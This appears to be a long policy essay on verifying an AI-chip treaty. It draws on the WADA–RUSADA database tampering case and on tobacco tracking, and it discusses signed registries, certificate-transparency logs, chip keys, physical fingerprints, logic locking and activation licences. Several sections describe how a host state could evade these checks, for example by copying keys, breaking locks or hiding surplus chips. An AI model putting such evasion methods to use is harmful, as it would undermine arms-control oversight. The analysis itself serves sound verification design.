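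A whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's database in October 2017. The news site Sports Integrity Initiative dates the copy to 3 September 2015. The copy still contained suspicious first results that the laboratory had neither followed up nor reported. WADA (2017) publicly announced that November that it had the copy.

WADA also wanted the laboratory's own database and the raw instrument data behind it, to confirm the true positives and clear the other athletes. Russia's Investigative Committee, a police agency that answers directly to the president, had sealed the laboratory as a crime scene, and the authorities refused access. In September 2018 WADA lifted RUSADA's suspension on the condition that WADA receive authentic data by the end of the year.

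A WADA team travelled to Moscow on 17 December but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on access. The court found that on the same day the laboratory's system administrator set the computer's clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 backups and erased the log of what he had done. Between 1 and 9 January another 19,982 files and folders disappeared. On 8 January he replaced the database with another version, backdated to May 2015. When he tried to restore the correct date, he mixed up the day and the month and set the clock to 1 August. WADA's experts copied more than 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January, and the changes continued on another server while they were there.

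WADA (2019) compared the new copy with the whistleblower's. Hundreds of suspected positives in the whistleblower's copy were missing from the new one, and somebody had deleted or altered the underlying files. Some of the deletions were made in 2016 or 2017, and others after WADA had set its condition.

The staff messages stored in the database also differed. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, three had different text, ten appeared only in the 2019 version and 25 only in the older one. One short note about handing something over had become a long message in which two managers discussed faking positive tests to collect money from athletes. The new messages supported Russia's claim that the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had invented the scandal as part of an extortion racket. Russian experts had pointed out the messages to WADA in August 2019, apparently expecting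 them to help their case.

### Which copy was genuine?

RUSADA's expert argued that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy, a reasonable objection because it was an unsigned file from a confidential source and RUSADA had received only part of it. WADA's experts answered by recovering deleted fragments from the data they had collected in Moscow, and these matched the whistleblower's copy.

The court decided it could find a breach without relying on the whistleblower's older copy. The altered messages had identification numbers out of sequence. Some were too long for the space the originals had occupied, so the database had stored them in two pieces, which happened nowhere else. Recovered logs contained the original wording. Having established this much, the court accepted that copy as evidence for the remaining additions and deletions. Questioned by WADA's lawyer, RUSADA's expert could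 not explain how the old messages could have got into the deleted parts of the Moscow data if they had never been real.

The administrator said in a written statement that he had been doing routine maintenance, but RUSADA did not make him available for questioning, saying he had pneumonia. Russian experts had said that he deleted the backups to free disk space, although about 93% of the disk was already free. The Investigative Committee of Russia maintained that its data were authentic and that the laboratory's former managers had logged in from abroad in 2015 and 2016. Those logins could not explain changes made in late 2018, since the last recorded remote access was in June 2016.

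In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled unanimously against RUSADA. *CAS Decision in the Arbitration WADA v. RUSADA* (2020) barred Russia's flag and anthem from the Olympic Games and world championships for two years, rather than the four WADA had asked for. RUSADA (2021) rejected the findings on tampering but did not challenge the award.

WADA had never accused RUSADA of altering the data, and RUSADA did not control the sealed laboratory. The court still held RUSADA responsible, because otherwise any country could escape responsibility by blaming its own authorities and the system "would be toothless". A chip treaty would need the same rule. If the host state could blame an unknown official for every altered entry, inspectors would have to identify the culprit inside a government that did not want to find him.

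The copy outside Russia's reach showed investigators what the missing and altered entries had once contained, but it did not prevent the edits. The administrator made them more than a year after WADA had announced that it held a copy, and the false dates and planted messages would have helped to discredit that copy. The court ordered RUSADA to contribute $1.27 million to WADA's costs for the investigation. Without signatures to settle which version was authentic, the case took 23 months from the collection of the data to the ruling. By comparison, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about four months.

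The copy also didn't replace everything that was lost, because it lacked the raw data. Inside the Games reported that the tampering could hamper up to 145 cases, nearly half of those involving the 298 athletes with the most suspicious samples. WADA later recovered much of the deleted material, according to SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned*. The Star's *Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026) reported that the investigation had led to 302 sanctions against 291 athletes by April 2026.

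### Tobacco records kept away from the manufacturer

Tobacco tracking already deals with manufacturers that may be dishonest. Under WHO's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, each state must set up a tracking system for the tobacco products made in or imported into its territory. Packs carry a code linked to records of the factory, machine, production shift, first customer and shipping route. The state must control the system and may not delegate any of its duties to the tobacco industry.

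The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/574* (2018) puts this into practice. Each member state appoints an independent body to generate the codes, so a manufacturer can't make up its own. After applying the codes, the manufacturer scans them, and a device from an independent supplier makes a record of the scan that the manufacturer can't alter. The data go to a primary repository run for that manufacturer by an outside company. A single secondary repository holds a copy of the data in all the primary repositories.

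Much of this would be useful for chips if the chip maker were the only suspect. Under a treaty, however, the host state would appoint the body that issues the codes. The EU's independence rules begin by requiring independence from the tobacco industry, which does not protect against a government that wants to give two chips the same code or record a working chip as destroyed.

The WHO protocol also lets each state hold its own records until another state requests them. A state must not "unreasonably withhold" the information, but it answers requests under its own law. A country that first asks in June gets the records as they stand in June and has no earlier copy to check them against. Russia similarly cited its criminal investigation when it refused WADA access to the laboratory, and the delay left time for the edits.

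The EU's secondary repository comes closer to what a chip treaty needs, because a member state that altered a primary repository would leave the central copy unchanged. The European Commission appointed the secondary repository's current operator, Dentsu International Switzerland, in June 2023, according to the Public Health Agency of Sweden's *The traceability system for tobacco products*. EU members accept the Commission in this role, but the United States and China have no such common authority. The secondary repository also copies whatever the primary repositories received, so a false report from the factory appears in both.

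Some proposals for chip registries leave the records with one government. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* would have the US Department of Commerce register high-end chips and require companies to report transfers. That could help the department find smuggled chips, but if the registry served as a treaty record, the United States would control the evidence about its own compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines an international agreement that would start with unique identifiers and a chip registry, then add random audits. To catch an edit made after they announce a visit, auditors need to know what the registry contained before the announcement.

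### Signed and countersigned declarations

The inspecting party can keep its own copy from the first day, with signatures that prove where each entry came from. A digital signature depends on a secret key. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. The procedure for a chip registry could work like this:

1. The host state writes an entry with the chip's identifier, status, location and date. It adds the entry's number in the sequence and the hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous entry.
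2. The host state signs the entry and sends it to the inspecting party.
3. The inspecting party checks the signature and the previous hash, adds the time of receipt and countersigns.
4. Both sides store the entry with both signatures.
5. To correct a mistake, the host state adds a new entry that refers to the old one. Nobody overwrites anything.

Suppose there are 1,000 entries, and entry 400 lists the chip as in service. An official changes it to "destroyed". The hash of entry 400 changes, so it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 401. The official can update that stored hash, but this changes entry 401's own hash, and the mismatch moves to entry 402. To hide the edit, the official would have to rewrite all 600 later entries and obtain new countersignatures for them and for entry 400. Even then, the last hash would differ from the one in the inspecting party's copy.

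Deleting an older entry breaks the chain in the same way. Deleting the newest entries would leave the chain intact, but the inspecting party would notice that it was shorter than its own copy. Setting a computer's clock back, as the Moscow administrator did, achieves little when the official time comes from the other side's countersignature.

The inspecting party could detect any change to past entries by storing only the latest hash, which takes up 32 bytes with a common method, but it wouldn't know what had changed. If it kept a copy of the entire registry, it could also see which chip's entry the host state had altered and what the entry was before. At 500 bytes per entry, a year's output of 5.9 million Nvidia chips would take up about three gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

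Signatures also help settle disputes between registries. Suppose the host state's registry lists the chip as destroyed and the inspecting party's copy lists it as in service. If the entries are unsigned, a third country can see that someone has changed a record but can't tell who. A third copy would help if at most one of the three keepers is lying, because the two honest copies would agree. If the entries are signed, two copies are enough, because the inspecting party can produce the "in service" entry with the host state's signature, which it could not have forged. Signatures also protect the host state against an inspecting party that invents a declaration to accuse it.

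The host state could claim that someone had stolen its key. The court's approach to RUSADA suggests holding each state responsible for everything signed with its key until it reports the key lost. The countersignatures would show which entries came before that report, so a state couldn't disown a declaration by reporting the key lost months later.

### Logs that prove their own history

Websites already use this kind of record on a much larger scale. When a browser opens a secure site, it checks a certificate from a trusted company, called a certificate authority, that vouches for the site's key. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used them to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers responded with a system of public logs, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper described in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). Major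 browsers now reject most new certificates unless they come with proof that the authority has submitted them to such logs.

The logs arrange their hashes in a tree. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The operator then signs the root. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies only 20 other hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. The reader combines them with the entry and checks that the result equals the root. For 5.9 million chips the proof needs 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. An inspector in a data centre could therefore check a chip's entry against the signed root without a copy of the registry or an internet connection. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

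The system has caught false entries as well as altered ones. In 2015 Google found from the logs that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domain that Google had never requested. This works because the owner of a website has a strong reason to look for false certificates in its name. Nobody in the host state has a similar reason to look for working chips that officials have marked as destroyed, so the inspecting party has to look for them.

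A dishonest operator can also run two logs, each with a complete and consistent history, and show each to different people. In the chip example, inspectors would get valid proofs for a log that lists the chip as "destroyed", while the chip's maker would get valid proofs for a log that lists it as "in service". The inspectors and the maker would discover the deception if they compared signed roots for the same log size, and the operator's signature on both roots would prove who was responsible.

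Browsers have not widely adopted such comparisons, partly because reporting which certificates a browser has seen can reveal which sites its user visits. A treaty registry has far fewer readers and doesn't raise this privacy problem. A root is 64 characters long, short enough for two embassies to compare by telephone each day. The comparison must use a channel that the host state can't alter. Otherwise, inspectors living near a data centre and using a local internet connection might receive both a false root and a false confirmation of it.

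With witness cosigning, readers don't need to contact one another. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2016) proposes that readers accept a statement only if a group of independent witnesses has signed it. In a chip registry, each witness would check that the new root extends the last one it signed, and would refuse to sign a second version. An inspector with no outside connection could then trust a root that arrived with enough signatures. In tests, a prototype collected signatures from more than 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds. A dozen could be enough for a treaty, and speed would hardly matter, but it would be hard to find a dozen that the United States and China both considered independent.

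### Two signatures or four registries

If every entry needs both sides' signatures, each side has a veto. The host state could refuse to sign an entry recording that inspectors had reported 40 chips missing. The inspecting party could refuse to countersign entries for new chips. Because the draft treaty stops production where tracking is not feasible, the inspecting party might use such refusals to shut down a rival's factories.

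Adding enough registries can remove the veto. The table assumes that at most one registry is dishonest and that this registry can delay messages between the others.

| Registries | Signatures needed per entry | Can one registry block an entry? | Can one dishonest registry get two conflicting versions approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
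| 4 | 3 | No | No |

If two of three registries must sign an entry, one dishonest registry can get two conflicting versions approved by signing "destroyed" with one honest registry and "in service" with the other. If three of four must sign, any two approved versions share at least two signers. With only one dishonest registry, at least one of those shared signers is honest and would not have signed both versions.

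The same reasoning applies when *f* of *N* registries may be dishonest. The system has to work even if all *f* refuse to sign, so it can require at most *N* − *f* signatures. Two groups of that size share at least *N* − 2*f* members. To guarantee that at least one shared member is honest, *N* − 2*f* must be larger than *f*, so *N* must be larger than 3*f*. Tolerating one dishonest registry therefore requires four registries in total, and tolerating two requires seven. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). Signatures can reduce the number of registries needed if messages always arrive on time, but a host state may control the networks that carry the messages.

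Choosing who runs the other two registries would be politically difficult. If the United States and China each ran one and each nominated an ally to run another, each would worry that the other controlled two of the four. Four registries are safe against only one dishonest member. To protect against a state and an ally acting together, the treaty would need seven registries and five signatures for each entry.

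A chip treaty may not need agreement of this kind, though. Payment systems have to prevent conflicting transactions, because the money may be gone within seconds. Chips seldom move, and only after 14 days' notice, so it is usually enough to discover a conflict the next day, which can be done by comparing two signed copies daily.

Changing what the signatures mean would also make the veto easier to remove. The inspecting party's countersignature could confirm only that it had received the declaration at a certain time, not that the declaration was true. If the inspecting party did not sign within, say, 48 hours, the treaty could let the host state have a third party confirm receipt instead. Either side could also add a signed objection to the log. The log would then contain both the host state's declaration and the inspectors' report of 40 missing chips, and neither side could suppress the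 other's entry.

### Keeping locations secret

A complete list of a country's AI chips would be valuable to a rival's intelligence service and, in a war, to its air force. The draft treaty already requires states to declare where their clusters are, but a government might refuse to give a rival a permanent, constantly updated copy of the details, especially if some of the chips did military work.

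One answer is to encrypt the sensitive parts. The inspecting party keeps the encrypted entries, and an international inspectorate holds the key, or several parties hold pieces of it. The encrypted entries still form a chain, so any later edit is as visible as before. But this leaves a rival holding the whole list, and if someone leaks the key ten years later, the host state can't take the copies back.

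A commitment avoids this. The host state combines a chip's location with a long random number and puts only the hash of the two into the entry. When inspectors select that chip, the host state reveals the location and the random number, and the inspectors check that the two produce the recorded hash. The host state can't change its answer, because no one knows how to find another location and random number with the same hash. Without the random number, if a country had 500 declared sites, a rival could calculate the hash of each one and see which matched.

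Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed a similar method for nuclear disarmament in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). A state would commit to a complete declaration of its sites and weapons at the beginning and reveal it in stages as negotiations progressed. They used North Korea as their example.

If the registry hid chip identifiers as well as locations, the host state could prepare two entries for one chip, with different locations, and later open whichever suited it. The identifier and status should therefore stay readable, so that inspectors can check that each identifier has only one current entry. This reveals how many chips the country has, which the treaty requires it to declare anyway. Even with the locations hidden, a rival could learn something if 5,000 entries changed on the same day. The host state could avoid that by renewing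 every commitment on a fixed schedule, such as the register's 90-day renewal, whether or not the chip had moved.

The host state might also say it had lost the random number for an entry it didn't want to reveal. The treaty would have to set a short deadline for opening entries and treat any entry the host state fails to open by then as false. If 1% of the entries gave false locations, a random sample of about 300 would probably include at least one of them, as with imaging chips. Inspectors would still have to visit the sites, because opening an entry shows only what the host state declared.

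### Lies told at entry

The log can't show that an entry was false when it was made. Suppose an official records a chip as destroyed but takes it away instead. Once the host state signs the entry and the inspecting party countersigns it, every copy of the log contains the same false record. Chips that the factory never declared have no entry to check.

The Moscow laboratory lied in this way when it reported false negative results to WADA's own database. The Russian authorities had no need to alter that database later because it already contained what they wanted. The laboratory's former director, Rodchenkov, revealed the scheme in 2016. The whistleblower's copy later supported his account, because it still contained first test results that conflicted with the reported ones. Chips leave similar traces in repair records, deliveries of spare parts and a data centre's power use. If the host state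 had to commit to these records daily, an official faking the destruction of chips would have to make all the records consistent at the time, without knowing which ones inspectors would later ask to see.

For entries as important as "destroyed", a countersignature should confirm more than that the entry was received. The draft treaty already requires the inspectorate to certify destruction, so an inspector could watch it happen, check the chip's tag and only then sign, which would make the entry as reliable as that inspector.

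Even a false entry has some value once the host state has signed it, because the state can't later claim that it reported something else. If a chip listed as destroyed in March turns up in a working server in June, the inspecting party can produce the signed entry. In Moscow, by contrast, somebody rewrote the records years later to fit a new account of events, and forensic experts had to work out what the originals had contained.

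## Keys held outside the host state

A countersigned registry preserves what the host state declared, but the host state still writes the declarations. The factory that declares 135,000 chips a month and keeps back another 15,000 could give the extra chips the identifiers of declared ones. If the inspecting party held a secret key that the host state did not have, it could get some evidence from the chips themselves. Such a key has three possible uses against duplicated identifiers.

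| Use | How it works | Effect on the 15,000 extra chips |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | An inspector asks a question that only the enrolled chip can answer | They can't pass for declared chips, but they still run |
| Certification | The inspecting party signs a certificate that ties one identifier to one chip | They have no certificate of their own, but they still run |
| Activation | The chip doesn't run until it receives a code from abroad | They stay unusable |

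Activation is the only use of the keys that limits what a hidden chip can do, and the only one that gives a foreign government power over the host state's computers. Every use depends on who could see the secret when it was created and on what the host state can do with the chip afterwards.

### Tags with one-time secret numbers

Fetter and Garwin, writing about weapons, proposed an electronic tag based on the one-time pad, an old encryption method in which the sender never uses a key twice. It would work like this:

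1. The inspecting party makes the tag at home and loads it with a series of secret numbers, different for every tag. It keeps a master list.
2. At an inspection, the inspector sends the tag an access code that works only for that tag and that reading.
3. The tag replies with its serial number, the number of times inspectors have read it and the next secret number, which it then erases.
4. The inspector compares the reply with the master list.

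The host state can record everything that passes between the inspector and the tag, but this won't help it copy the tag, because each reading needs a different code and produces a different number. If the tag didn't require a code, the host state could read out the unused numbers and load them into a second tag. Fetter and Garwin are confident enough in this arrangement to let the host state supply the communications line between the inspecting party and the tag. At 16 bytes per number, a list of 1,000 numbers for each of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 would take up about 94 gigabytes, which is easy to store.

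The inspecting party chooses the tag's secret numbers with nobody from the host state present, but the host state then holds the tag for years. Fetter and Garwin suggest shielding the tag's microchip and wrapping it in a membrane that makes the tag destroy its secrets if anyone breaks through.

How strong this protection must be depends on whether each tag is unique. Opening a unique tag reveals only that tag's numbers and leaves a damaged tag for inspectors to find, so the protection only has to prevent undetected opening. A state might prefer identical tags so that nobody could track individual weapons, but it could then break open a few, learn the shared secret and make unlimited copies. AI chips would have individual identifiers anyway, so a chip treaty could use unique tags, which are easier to protect.

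The tag has two other weaknesses. It authenticates itself rather than the processor, so someone still has to fix it firmly to the silicon. The inspecting party could also invent a reading, because it has the master list of secret numbers. If it accused the host state of keeping chip 412 in the wrong building and produced the correct number as proof, a third country couldn't tell whether the number had come from the tag or from the list.

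### Keys made in the host state's factory

Public-key cryptography removes the need for the master list. The chip holds a private key, and anyone may have the matching public key. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. If the inspecting party never had the private key, it can't fake an answer, and a thief who copies its files gets nothing useful.

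At enrolment, the inspecting party can also certify the chip by signing a statement that links its identifier to its public key, using a signing key kept outside the host state. An inspector in a data centre can later check the certificate and the chip's response without contacting anyone. If the host state gives a second chip the same identifier but a different private key, that chip fails the test. It can't get its own certificate either, because the inspecting party would see that the identifier already has one.

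These checks work only if a single chip has the private key. If the factory generates the keys and loads them into the chips, it can save a copy and load it into a second chip. Both chips will then answer every question correctly, even one that has never been asked before.

The chip could instead generate its own key from electrical noise, so no operator needs to see it. But the designer might replace the noise with a sequence that the host state can reproduce, and inspectors would see nothing odd in the public keys. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report series on security hardware for AI chips, mention a possible precedent. There is speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards, one of which was a method for generating random numbers.

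If each side contributes a random number and the chip combines them, neither side alone can predict the key. The chip still has to keep the key secret, and a chip designed by the host state could have a hidden way to reveal it. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the design of at least the part that handles keys, and to image that part in a sample of finished chips.

Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the problems that arise when neither the designer nor the manufacturer can be trusted. They also raise a problem with firmware, the basic software stored in a chip. Chips normally accept firmware updates signed by the designer, so a designer under government orders could sign an update that reveals the private key, even years after the chip was properly enrolled. Baker and colleagues think the designer's signing key would have to be revocable. The treaty could then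 require both sides to sign each update, though this would let the inspecting party delay an urgent security fix. Some of the firmware is often fixed at manufacture, so no update can repair a flaw in that part.

Commercial chips already have a related feature called remote attestation. A protected area of the processor signs evidence of which program it is running, so that a distant customer can check. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of links between AI and cryptographic technology, point out that the protocol doesn't stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations. They could then add a fake processor to a network, possibly without detection, though this wouldn't necessarily let them read data inside genuine processors already running.

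Under a treaty, a host state might only need to fake its chips' responses to inspectors. If it had copies of 1,000 chips' private keys, it could move the chips to a secret site and use an ordinary server to respond in their place. To detect this, inspectors would have to see the chips or set a calculation that only the real hardware could finish in time.

Remote attestation also gives little protection against the machine's owner. Allen and colleagues explain that the protected areas defend against other software on the same machine, and that newer server versions gave up some resistance to physical attack to protect much more memory with little overhead. Cloud customers rely on the data centre operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, but under a treaty the operator may be the attacker.

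Attackers can also succeed using software alone. One flaw in Intel processors let them extract secrets and forge attestations without physical access to the machine. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in such protections from Intel and its competitor AMD. They also note that some products have improved, and that publicly known methods of breaking into iPhones now work only on phones with outdated software. But Apple controls the iPhone's design and wants its protections to work, and an inspecting party could not assume that a host state's chip designer wants the same.

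### Enrolling a chip's physical responses

A chip's electrical fingerprint can replace an installed key, so the factory never loads a secret that it could copy. At enrolment, the inspecting party applies many test signals to the chip, records the responses and takes the list abroad. At each later inspection, it applies an unused signal from the list and compares the chip's response with the recorded one.

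However, anyone who has the chip before enrolment can take the same measurements. If the fingerprint is a fixed start-up pattern, one reading captures it. Some circuits accept more test signals than anyone could try, but in 2010 researchers led by Ulrich Rührmair showed that machine learning could predict the responses of several such designs from a limited sample. A factory that could predict the responses accurately could build a second chip that passed the test.

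Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, deal with the moment when a test facility switches on a new chip for the first time. A dishonest facility could copy the chip's identifier during registration and use it to register a counterfeit. Their design, CITADEL, handles registration as follows:

1. The facility puts the chip inside a hardware security module, a hardened device for handling keys.
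2. The chip measures physical responses in several of its blocks and combines them into an identifier. It keeps the other blocks switched off during each measurement so that they can't eavesdrop.
3. The chip encrypts the identifier with a key from the module and sends it to an outside database.
4. The database rejects any identifier it already has. It then marks the chip as registered and refuses further registration requests from it.

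The scheme depends entirely on the security module. Raj and colleagues compare it to a cash machine, which somebody might destroy but whose transactions they can't corrupt, an assumption taken from earlier research. For a treaty, the inspecting party would have to build the module, bring it to the factory and guard it. If the host state supplied it, the test facility could see everything again.

CITADEL guards against the factory, the test facility and later users, but not against a designer who makes the chip report a stored pattern. The designer of a Huawei or Nvidia chip may be under the host state's orders, so a guarded module would receive data from a circuit that nobody had checked.

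Enrolment would not slow a factory down much. If it took ten seconds per chip, one module could enrol the 135,000 declared chips in about 16 days of continuous work. But the factory decides which chips to put in the module, and Raj and colleagues mention that a dishonest facility could keep unregistered chips for itself. In the example, the factory would not put the 15,000 extra chips in the module, and the module's records of the other chips would still be complete and correct.

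### Locks against overproduction

Chip designers who use outside factories worry that the factory will make extra copies to sell. Two of their defences, integrated-circuit metering and logic locking, are close to the activation lock that a treaty would need.

Metering lets the designer control how many chips work. In active metering, each new chip starts in a locked state that depends on its own physical variations. The factory reads this state and sends it to the keyholder, who calculates a code that unlocks only that chip. If the keyholder is the inspecting party, it can cap the factory's output without knowing the yield. If it has issued 135,000 codes, at most 135,000 chips work, whatever the factory says about failures. The factory could request 150,000 codes and later report 15,000 chips as broken, but the draft treaty's rule for broken chips would still count those 15,000 as working.

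This would be a big improvement on estimating yield from wafer samples and scrap, if the lock held.

Logic locking adds components to a circuit so that the circuit gives wrong results until it receives the right key. CITADEL uses a version of this to hide the working design from the factory. In simple versions, all chips of the same design share one key, so one leaked key unlocks the whole production run.

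Researchers have broken many of these locks. In 2015, Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik tested six published logic-locking schemes and recovered the keys to 418 of 441 circuits. Their method gradually eliminates wrong keys by comparing the locked design with the behaviour of a working chip, and a host state would have both.

Later schemes resisted that attack, but researchers found other weaknesses, such as traces of the lock in the circuit's structure. Laboratories have also read keys from running chips with optical instruments. Most tests of locking schemes used circuits far smaller than an AI processor, so the lock on a real AI processor may be harder to attack. But Raj and colleagues call the field an arms race, and they don't defend CITADEL's particular lock, because they can imagine someone breaking it.

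### When the host state owns the design

Locking research treats the designer as the victim, but a designer working for the host state has the original circuit without the lock and can send that version to the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose putting a security processor beside each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check what the chip does and restrict it if necessary. They include chips secretly manufactured without the required safeguards among the main threats to their proposal.

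The lock does make skimming harder. Extra chips from the declared production line come from the same masks as the declared chips, so they also have the lock. To obtain unlocked ones, the host state has to do one of the following:

- **Make an unlocked version.** This means ordering another set of masks and running separate wafers. More employees would know, and inspectors who counted wafers might notice.
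- **Hide a bypass in the declared design.** Every chip then contains it, including any that inspectors take apart.
- **Break the lock chip by chip.** If this took a laboratory one day per chip, the 180,000 extra chips made in a year would occupy nearly 500 laboratories.

The last option becomes easy if all the chips share a key or if software can exploit a flaw in the lock. An activation lock should therefore use a different key for each chip.

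The same lock would be stronger evidence about American chips than about Chinese ones, at least while Nvidia's leading chips are made abroad, because Nvidia would need TSMC's help to make an unlocked chip.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest locking the equipment in the factory that makes their security processors, so that each machine would produce only the approved design until a representative of the international body authorised another. In an AI chip factory, this could prevent the unlocked version from reaching a wafer. There would be far fewer locks to protect, but the host state's engineers would still work with those machines every day.

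### Licences that expire

A chip activated for life can leave its declared data centre the next day and still work. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive confirmation that they are complying with the rules, so a hidden cluster of these chips would soon become useless.

How soon depends on the length of the licence. On the figures from the draft treaty, these clusters would need the following times to reach the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup> operations:

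| H100s in the hidden cluster | Time to reach the limit | Would a 30-day licence expire first? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | No |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | No |

The table assumes that the chips disappear just after renewal. Licences would have to last less than 12 days to stop the cluster of 1,000. A dispute between the two governments could then shut down every legal data centre in the host state within 12 days.

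Even short licences work only on chips with a secure lock. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means.

### Inspecting secured chips for tampering

Since the host state designs, makes and keeps the chips, inspectors need to check that the safeguards still work. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. Testers would feed each device unexpected inputs to see how it behaves, tamper with it to see whether it disables itself, and image at least some of the sample in detail.

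The factory in the example declares 1.62 million chips a year, so inspectors who test one in every 1,000 would test 1,620, worth about $50 million at the price of an H100. The chance that this sample includes at least one altered device is 10% if the factory has altered 100, 63% if it has altered 1,000 and 95% if it has altered 3,000. Testing at this rate is affordable but won't reliably detect small-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to smuggle a powerful AI model out of a secured system.

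They would also have someone other than the manufacturer do the testing, and would send chips to test sites and customers at random, so a factory that managed to make an altered batch couldn't direct it to the intended data centre. The host state might try to collect those chips later, but the draft treaty would require notice and approval for each transfer.

Factory tests can't detect later tampering, and the host state has years to work on the chips in its own laboratories. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures for monitoring devices, with routine inspection of a random sample. Tamper-evident enclosures around AI chips would need the same inspections, including a check that the chip inside is still the enrolled one.

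If the inspecting party watched the enrolment, examined the design and finds the enclosure intact, a correct answer is good evidence that this is the chip it enrolled. A second chip with the same identifier would fail the test, so extra chips with copied identifiers are as easy to expose as chips with no tag, provided that they are at sites open to inspection.

The keys provide no evidence about chips that were never enrolled. The 135,000 declared chips would give correct answers whether or not there were 15,000 more in another building.

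### China's questions about the H20

An activation key would let a foreign government switch off the host state's computers, or at least refuse to switch on new ones. China raised a similar concern over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025).

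According to China Daily (2025), the regulator pointed out that some US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had disclosed that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. China was in much the same position as a treaty's inspecting party, because it had an assurance from a company under a rival's jurisdiction and would have needed the design files and extensive laboratory work to confirm it.

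Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues against such controls in principle. It calls a built-in kill switch a gift to hackers and hostile actors, because anyone who took control of it could disable the hardware, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure customers, but the security argument holds for a treaty too. Attackers could unlock hidden chips by stealing the activation key, or stop legal chips from working by sabotaging the licensing system.

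Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the authorities recover the key. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key, so neither could decrypt anything alone, but a foreign buyer gained little from the split because both agencies belonged to the US government. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could bypass the government's access and keep the encryption. A treaty lock could also fail because the host state doesn't trust the keyholders or because an uncooperative owner can bypass the mechanism.

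### Nvidia's location software

Sixteen months after the H20 dispute began, Nvidia made a form of tracking compulsory for some customers. Its software, Fleet Intelligence, lets a customer verify the identity and location of its chips. When Nvidia first described the service, installation was optional. The program would send read-only data to an Nvidia portal and could not change how the chips worked, and Nvidia planned to publish the code. A later general release included Nvidia's integrity and attestation checks.

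On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips. The records are for audits by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the wider compliance overhaul was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, about 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

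The software can't disable anything, so it doesn't conflict with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches. Another state might still object to it because a US company decides who must use it, a US agency audits the results, and the new requirement applies only outside the United States. If the United States were the host state, Chinese inspectors would rely on records from a company that Washington can give orders to. Nvidia also made an optional tool mandatory in about a year, so a foreign government would reasonably want to know who could change the rules again.

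### Keys that cannot disable a chip

The simplest way to address the fear of coercion is to use foreign-held keys only for authentication and certification. The host state's chips would then keep running if the inspecting party withdrew its cooperation, but so would any hidden chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the inspecting party can see every activation but can't refuse one. The host state would hold a small, known set of licensing chips that alone could approve requests, and the inspecting party would monitor all communication with them. In the production example, the host state could activate all 150,000 chips, but the inspecting party would see 150,000 approvals when only 135,000 chips had been declared. Sabotaging the licensing chips would leave the host state without licences, so Baker and colleagues would keep backups in highly secure places.

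The compromise works only if, as with every other key, the host state has no copy of the licensing key outside the monitored chips. With a copy, it could approve the extra 15,000 in secret. Both sides would need to be present when the licensing chips generated their keys, and both would need confidence in the design.

A treaty could also use an activation lock that, once opened, stays open. The inspecting party could delay the activation of new chips but couldn't switch off those already working, which would make the key much less useful as a threat. Surplus chips from the factory would still be unusable while locked. The lock wouldn't stop chips from disappearing after activation, so inspectors would have to catch those through the registry and site visits.

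### Reciprocal keys and approval by several states

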